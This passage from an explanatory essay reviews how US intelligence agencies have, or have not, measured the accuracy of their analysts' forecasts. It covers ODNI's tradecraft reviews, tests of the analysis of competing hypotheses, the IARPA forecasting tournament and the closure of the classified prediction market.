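The 2011 committee proposed giving analysts their personal results, which would show them how well calibrated they were. Kelly and Mandel's review of earlier research distinguishes between telling people the right answers and showing them how their confidence compared with their results. Several experiments found that the comparison improved calibration, though others did not. Telling people the answers sometimes pushed them from overconfidence into underconfidence. No known published trial has tested the committee's proposal directly, by having an agency give calibration scores to some of its analysts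 and withhold them from others.

### What ODNI's reviewers measure

*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes how ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group checks the quality of analysis across the US intelligence community. Each year the group takes a random sample of reports and grades them from 0 to 3 on the tradecraft standards in Directive 203, such as describing sources properly and considering alternatives. Two graders score each report separately and then agree on a grade, which a third person reviews. The group sends a summary to Congress.

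The group grades eight of the nine tradecraft standards. It leaves out the one on accurate judgments because accuracy is so hard to determine.

The agencies run similar reviews. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, pairs of analysts grade reports from other divisions and explain each score, but the agency publishes the results internally only as totals. The agency intends the reviews to show where it needs more training. Individual analysts do not get their scores, so even on tradecraft they lack the personal feedback the 2011 committee wanted.

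Riehle, a former US intelligence officer, found one declassified exception. The standards group has assessed accuracy when asked. A 2016 report on the Office of Naval Intelligence judged that 87 percent of the wider community's forecasts "tested accurate", compared with about 56 percent of the naval office's. It also rated 45 percent of all judgments "unclear". A percentage of accurate forecasts is a much cruder measure than a Brier score, and it does not show whether events that analysts called "likely" happened as often as that word implies.

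Barbara Mellers, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who helped lead a large forecasting project, said that the intelligence community still lacked the kind of feedback that drives progress. She was speaking at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018). She argued that without a numerical measure of accuracy, analysts can hardly learn to improve and agencies cannot tell whether new tools or training work.

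Analysts with high tradecraft grades might still make more accurate forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, described relying on this link as a massive bet that the agencies had made without checking it. They proposed a simple test of whether analysts whose supervisors rated their methods highly went on to forecast more accurately.

It is fairly clear that ODNI's regular reviews do not score accuracy, but less clear what individual agencies do in private. An internal prediction market scored some forecasts, though not the agencies' reports, and other scoring may be classified. Mandel and Irwin wrote in 2021 that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so a large hidden programme is unlikely, though small ones could exist.

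### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

ODNI has since lost much of its staff. In August 2025 Director Tulsi Gabbard announced a reorganisation that ODNI (2025) said would shrink the office by over 40 percent. Officials gave reporters slightly different figures. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), the office had nearly 2,000 employees in February and would keep about 1,300, a cut of roughly 35 percent.

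The reorganisation abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which produced long-range forecasts. In a fact sheet, ODNI justified this partly by saying that Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the group's *Global Trends* report and found that it violated tradecraft standards. Outsiders cannot easily check this finding, because it rests on the reviewers' opinion of a draft. A record of scored forecasts would have given both sides firmer evidence.

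More cuts followed in 2026 under the acting director, Bill Pulte. In June, the office dismissed six people and returned 45 to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). In July, hours before the Senate voted on Jay Clayton's nomination as director, Pulte announced a 30 percent staff reduction and a fifth round of dismissals (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026). By November, Clayton was asking some of the dismissed staff to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

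There is no known public account of how these cuts affected the Analytic Integrity and Standards Group. The 2004 act requires reviews of this kind, and there is no sign that Congress has repealed the requirement, so some form of the work has probably continued, perhaps with fewer people.

### The case against scoring accuracy

Abbot Smith, a CIA analyst, tried to work out how often National Intelligence Estimates had been right. He reported in 1969 that this "proved to be impossible", because many of the judgments were too vague and evidence of what had happened was often missing.

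Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, showed that vague wording does not always prevent scoring. They asked several readers to assign a probability to each forecast, averaged the answers, and had experts judge the outcome without seeing the forecast. For a 2007 judgment that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq, five readers gave probabilities between 70 and 85 percent. One expert later judged the forecast false, and another could not say what "major driver" meant.

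They scored 144 forecasts from ten documents in this way, including the key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. Of the 34 forecasts that readers judged about 80 percent likely, 28 came true. On average, the forecasts were off by about 10 percentage points and slightly overconfident. The sample is too small to rate the estimates, but it shows the method works. The method also addresses part of Smith's complaint, since wide disagreement among readers is evidence that a forecast conveys little.

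Analysts also object that a forecast can be wrong despite good analysis, or right by luck despite poor analysis. This is true of any single forecast, and Lehner and colleagues agreed that a critical review is the better way to examine one surprising failure. Scores are useful for deciding whether a customer should trust the next forecast. To decide that, an agency needs to know how often events happen after it has called them very unlikely.

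Warnings are harder to score because officials may act on them and prevent the event. Lehner and colleagues proposed comparing the scores of forecasts that had influenced events with the scores of those that had not. They saw no sign of the problem in their own data, but eight of their ten documents came from private publishers, whose forecasts governments are less likely to act on. The proposal also requires knowing which forecasts had an influence, and often nobody can tell. Scores are most reliable for events that US policy barely affects. Early warnings of improbable events are less of a problem, since an analyst who gives many events a 10 percent chance should expect most of them not to happen.

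Other critics say that forecasting is not an analyst's main job. Gary Klein, a psychologist who spoke at the same 2018 workshop as Mellers, said it was misguided to evaluate analysts solely on forecasting accuracy, because forecasts must also be useful and agencies need insights as well as fewer mistakes. He described an analyst who had foreseen that Germany could reunify, but the agency buried the idea in caveats. The Canadian data support part of his case, since a quarter of the judgments explained events instead of predicting them. Accurate forecasts can also fail to influence policy. Riehle cites a 1990 estimate that correctly predicted the break-up of Yugoslavia but had little effect on US decisions.

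Scores also leave out questions that nobody asked. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and found 25 correct and three wrong, but it had failed to foresee the Berlin blockade and North Korea's invasion of the South. These objections are good reasons to keep reviewing failures and usefulness, but accuracy is still worth measuring. The 2011 committee did not propose to judge analysts on accuracy alone.

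Fear of blame is probably the greatest practical obstacle to scoring. Tetlock and Mellers wrote that critics attack the agencies for missing a threat and then, after the next false alarm, for exaggerating one. The agencies respond by becoming quicker or slower to warn, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other but doesn't make them better at telling real threats from false ones. Under such pressure, it makes sense for them to protect themselves with vague language. Tetlock and Mellers argued that a long record of scores would protect the agencies better, because they could show that events they gave a 10 percent chance do happen about one time in ten.

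This protection works only if critics can see the record. Tetlock and Mellers wanted the agencies to be open about their accuracy with Congress and the White House, whereas the 2011 committee wanted the results to go to the Director, to show commitment at the highest level. An agency could share totals with its overseers and keep individual results private, much as the Defense Intelligence Agency already reports its tradecraft grades. But critics could still use the totals against the agency in a bad year, and Tetlock and Mellers conceded that some politicians may prefer to keep the agencies as a convenient target.

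## Testing analytic methods against each other

Structured analytic techniques were the National Research Council committee's main example of methods that intelligence agencies had adopted without knowing whether they worked. Former intelligence officers had devised most of them to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too early and then looking only for evidence that supports it. By 2011, introductory courses taught the techniques and agency computers had versions of them. The committee saw theoretical reasons why they might either improve analysis or interfere with it. Tetlock and Mellers wrote that year that there was no evidence for the benefits assumed in courses required of every trainee.

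### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In outline, the analyst:

1. lists all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues;
2. lists the evidence and arguments that bear on them;
3. draws a matrix with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis, and marks whether the two are consistent;
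4. removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well;
5. ranks the hypotheses, favouring the one with the least evidence against it;
6. checks whether the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted;
7. reports how likely all the hypotheses are, and which future events would change the ranking.

Imagine that a country recalls its diplomats, puts its forces on alert and moves field hospitals to a border.

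| Evidence | It plans to attack | It hopes to deter an attack | It is holding an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats recalled | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |
| Forces on alert | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Field hospitals moved | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

The alert is consistent with every hypothesis, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Only the evidence about the hospitals distinguishes an attack from deterrence. The analyst would rank an attack first because no evidence counts against it.

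The National Research Council committee's first objection was that the matrix ignores how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. Suppose that only 5 percent of such crises lead to an attack, and that this combination of evidence appears in 20 percent of the crises that do and 10 percent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 crises, 50 would lead to an attack, and 10 of those would show the evidence, as would 95 of the other 950. The chance of an attack given the evidence is therefore 10/105, or about 9.5 percent. That is nearly double the original 5 percent, but an attack is still unlikely. The chance would exceed 50 percent only if the evidence were more than 19 times as common before an attack as in other crises.

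An analyst could add the low rate of past attacks to the matrix as another row, but a single mark would give it far too little weight. The marks are also too crude to show how strongly evidence counts against a hypothesis. "Inconsistent" may mean that the hypothesis makes the evidence half as likely or almost impossible, and the committee wanted analysts to judge those probabilities explicitly. It also warned that adding unlikely hypotheses to the matrix can make the analyst's favourite look stronger than it is.

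### What later tests found

Dhami, Belton and Mandel ran the kind of test the committee had asked for and reported it in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without analysis of competing hypotheses on a problem with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts who had learned the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The technique may also have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

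In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts who used the technique with analysts who did not. Those who used it were better at judging which information was useful, but the others gave slightly more accurate probabilities. A statistical correction helped far more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged the analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61 percent. The two papers seem to draw on the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence. The analysts were also new to the technique, and their results might improve with practice.

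Whitesmith (2019) tested the same technique in a separate experiment, reported in *The efficacy of ACH in mitigating serial position effects and confirmation bias in an intelligence analysis scenario*. The technique did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people received the evidence.

RAND, a research organisation that works for the US government, reported a more favourable result. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) reviewed a small set of intelligence publications and found that those using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications. This breadth helps customers who have to prepare for surprises, but the review did not measure accuracy, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for topics that already called for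 a broad treatment. The review also found that the agencies still had no systematic way of evaluating the techniques five years after the committee's report.

Manger and van der Weide asked more broadly whether more rigorous reports contain more accurate forecasts. Dutch trainees learned a standard process built on structured techniques, then used open sources to write reports on real security questions. Raters graded 105 of the reports on seven of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203, for a total of 0 to 21 points. Reports with higher grades tended to have better Brier scores, though the link was fairly weak (a correlation of −0.36, negative because lower Brier scores are better). Among the 80 forecasts that gave a probability above or below 50 percent, the correct ones came from markedly more rigorous reports.

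This is close to the test that Tetlock and Mellers had proposed in 2011, and it gives some support to their "massive bet" on tradecraft but much less to structured techniques. Grades for considering alternatives, the habit that the analysis of competing hypotheses is supposed to build, had no significant relation to the Brier score. All the trainees had learned the techniques, so there was no comparison group. Being better informed may also have led some trainees both to write more rigorous reports and to make better forecasts.

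The case for teaching the analysis of competing hypotheses as a way to improve accuracy is therefore weak. Dozens of other techniques have had even less testing, and Manger and van der Weide cite research suggesting that working analysts rarely use any of them.

### The "Analytical Olympics" and the IARPA tournament

The 2011 committee proposed an "Analytical Olympics", a regular contest between analysts and between methods on near-future or past events. Scoring it on calibration alone would have rewarded competitors who gave every event the same average probability, so a Brier score would have been a better measure.

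In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's agency for experimental research, began a large contest of this sort called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. The programme ran four yearly forecasting tournaments until 2015. IARPA chose five university and industry teams, gave them the same questions and scored their answers with the Brier rule. The questions covered topics such as pandemics, United Nations negotiations, changes of leadership and economic trends, and each had an outcome that could be checked. Tetlock and Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which collected more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

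*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) dates the programme's funding to 2010, the year before the report appeared, so the programme did not result from the report. The two did share people and ideas, since Tetlock sat on the committee and ODNI backed both.

The Good Judgment Project improved its forecasts in four ways:

- **Training.** Volunteers learned about common biases and were taught to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events had happened before. Figures from Mellers's team, quoted by Manger and van der Weide, put the trained forecasters' Brier scores at 0.20 and 0.21 in the first two years, against 0.22 and 0.23 for the untrained. That is an improvement of about 9 percent.
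- **Teams.** Forecasters who worked in groups did better than those who worked alone.
- **Selection.** The project picked out the top 2 percent as "superforecasters". They scored 0.125, more than 40 percent better than untrained volunteers. They also worked together in teams, so selection does not explain the whole gap.
- **Aggregation.** An algorithm combined the forecasts and gave more weight to people with good records. It could then push the result away from 50 percent. If many people with different information each think an event is 70 percent likely, their combined information usually justifies a higher figure.

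The volunteers' scores can be compared with each other, but not with those of the Canadian analysts. According to the National Academies workshop record, IARPA's version of the Brier score ran from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version used for the Canadian analysts.

Tetlock and Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project as a whole beat IARPA's control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. These large margins make the tournament the strongest evidence that the methods the committee favoured can improve political forecasts.

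The tournament still differed from the contest that the committee had described. Most competitors were members of the public, who chose which questions to answer and could update their forecasts as often as they liked. The teams tested ways of eliciting and combining probabilities but did not compare them with structured analytic techniques. The tournament also did not show how working analysts would perform with secret sources, fixed deadlines and managers to satisfy.

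### The classified prediction market

In 2010 IARPA and ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards office opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market to working analysts on the agencies' classified network. When the committee called for systematic evaluation of prediction markets in 2011, it was again recommending something that had already begun.

Participants traded contracts on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If a contract pays 100 points when the event happens and trades at 60, the price implies a chance of about 60 percent. An analyst who thinks the chance is 80 percent can buy at 60 and expect to gain 20 points, and the purchase pushes the price up. The market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to Samotin and colleagues, though only several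 hundred took part regularly.

The market gave its traders much of the feedback that the committee wanted analysts to have. But they were volunteers, and probably more comfortable with numbers than most of their colleagues.

### Was the market better than analysts' reports?

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's forecasts with those in 41 highly regarded intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014. Stastny and Lehner turned statements in the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. Because the reports gave no numerical probabilities, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied, as in Lehner's earlier study. On average, the market's forecasts were 30 percentage points from the outcome and the reports' were 42.

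The market's lead does not seem to come from its traders having newer information, even though the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. Such an advantage should have grown with the delay, but the lead shrank from 17 points for the shortest delays to 2 for the longest. The market also stayed ahead when the readers took recent events into account.

Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. Only four of the 15 events with a market probability of 60 to 80 percent happened, as did eight of the 24 events given that probability in the reports.

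Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the comparison was unfair to the reports. The readers had given their own forecasts just before estimating what each report implied, and their own views may have coloured the estimates. Using the same data, Mandel calculated Brier scores for all the forecasts:

| Source of the forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |
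| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |

Five people working alone matched a market with thousands of members before they read the reports. Afterward they did slightly better than the market, though the difference could be due to chance. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the market won because of the wisdom of crowds.

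Mandel's other main argument is less decisive. The readers' own forecasts were strongly correlated (0.52) with their estimates of what the reports implied, which Mandel took as a sign that the readers had confused the two. But if the forecasts and the reports were both sensible, they would often match anyway. A bigger problem is that the readers interpreted the reports very differently. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, their estimates of what the reports implied were at least 50 points apart.

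The study is therefore better evidence of what customers would take from the reports than of what the analysts who wrote them believed. An official who wanted a probability would have done better to use the market's than to infer one from the text. No one knows whether the analysts would have beaten the market if they had written down numbers. Mandel proposed to find out by giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, some using the official probability words and others using numbers. That trial would come close to the "Analytical Olympics", but there is no known public record of one.

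In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast away from the report's conclusion, and in 32 of these the forecast became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner inferred that the readers had learned from the reports' analysis of causes even when they rejected the forecast. They suggested using crowds to estimate what will happen and written analysis to explain why.

### The market against the tournament

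*Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2015) compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that both answered. The project's best method of combining forecasts had an error score about 35 percent lower than the market's, although its volunteers had no access to secret information.

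The winning method drew on a pool of thousands of volunteers, so, as Oliver pointed out in an online discussion, the comparison did not test superforecasters as such. It does not show that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent, although people often cite it as proof of that. The project also ran a prediction market among its volunteers, which did about as well as the classified one. Much of the gap therefore probably came from how the project combined forecasts rather than from better forecasters. This was encouraging for the agencies, because they could have changed the method without replacing any analysts.

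### Why the market closed

After the research ended, the market needed an agency to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council ran it for a time, then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. Funding ran out in 2020. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use the tournament's polling methods in finished reports, though the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material.

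The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or the tournament, and sorted their explanations into five groups:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including a lack of incentives for analysts | 60% |
| Little interest in probabilities among decision makers | 56% |
| Little awareness of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
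| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Distrust of methods that people could not follow | 8% |

Some interviewees thought that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. Others pointed out that a junior analyst's view counted as much as a senior one's in the market, or that no office was responsible for putting such tools to use. One argued that most important decisions do not depend on whether a risk is 20 or 40 percent. That may be true of many diplomatic choices, but doubling the chance of an attack can easily change whether a precaution is worthwhile.

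The percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample was small and interviewees were asked how to help future projects survive, not directly why the market had failed. However, the market's history supports the main finding. The agencies had a working system and evidence in its favour, but no senior official wanted the results enough to pay for them. Many interviewees thought that one such official could have changed analysts' incentives, for example by putting the forecasts in the President's daily briefing.

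Sixty percent of them favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality.

### After 2020

IARPA had meanwhile moved on to the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human forecasters with computer models, and a programme called FOCUS, which studied judgments about what would have happened if events had gone differently. Neither replaced a market in which analysts forecast every day. In 2022 a University of Maryland laboratory that works with the intelligence agencies began running INFER, a public forecasting site meant to inform government decisions. Half of the 18 interviewees who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion preferred an unclassified platform of this kind. Such a platform can draw on more people and share its results more easily, but it cannot use secret information.

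Turan, Hickman and Barrett were still arguing for crowd forecasting at ODNI in their December 2024 memo, *Collaborative Intelligence*. They quote Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who estimated that even a one-point improvement in forecasting the results of strategies as costly as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would be worth tens of billions of dollars. It is unclear whether the agencies have a classified successor to the market in 2026.
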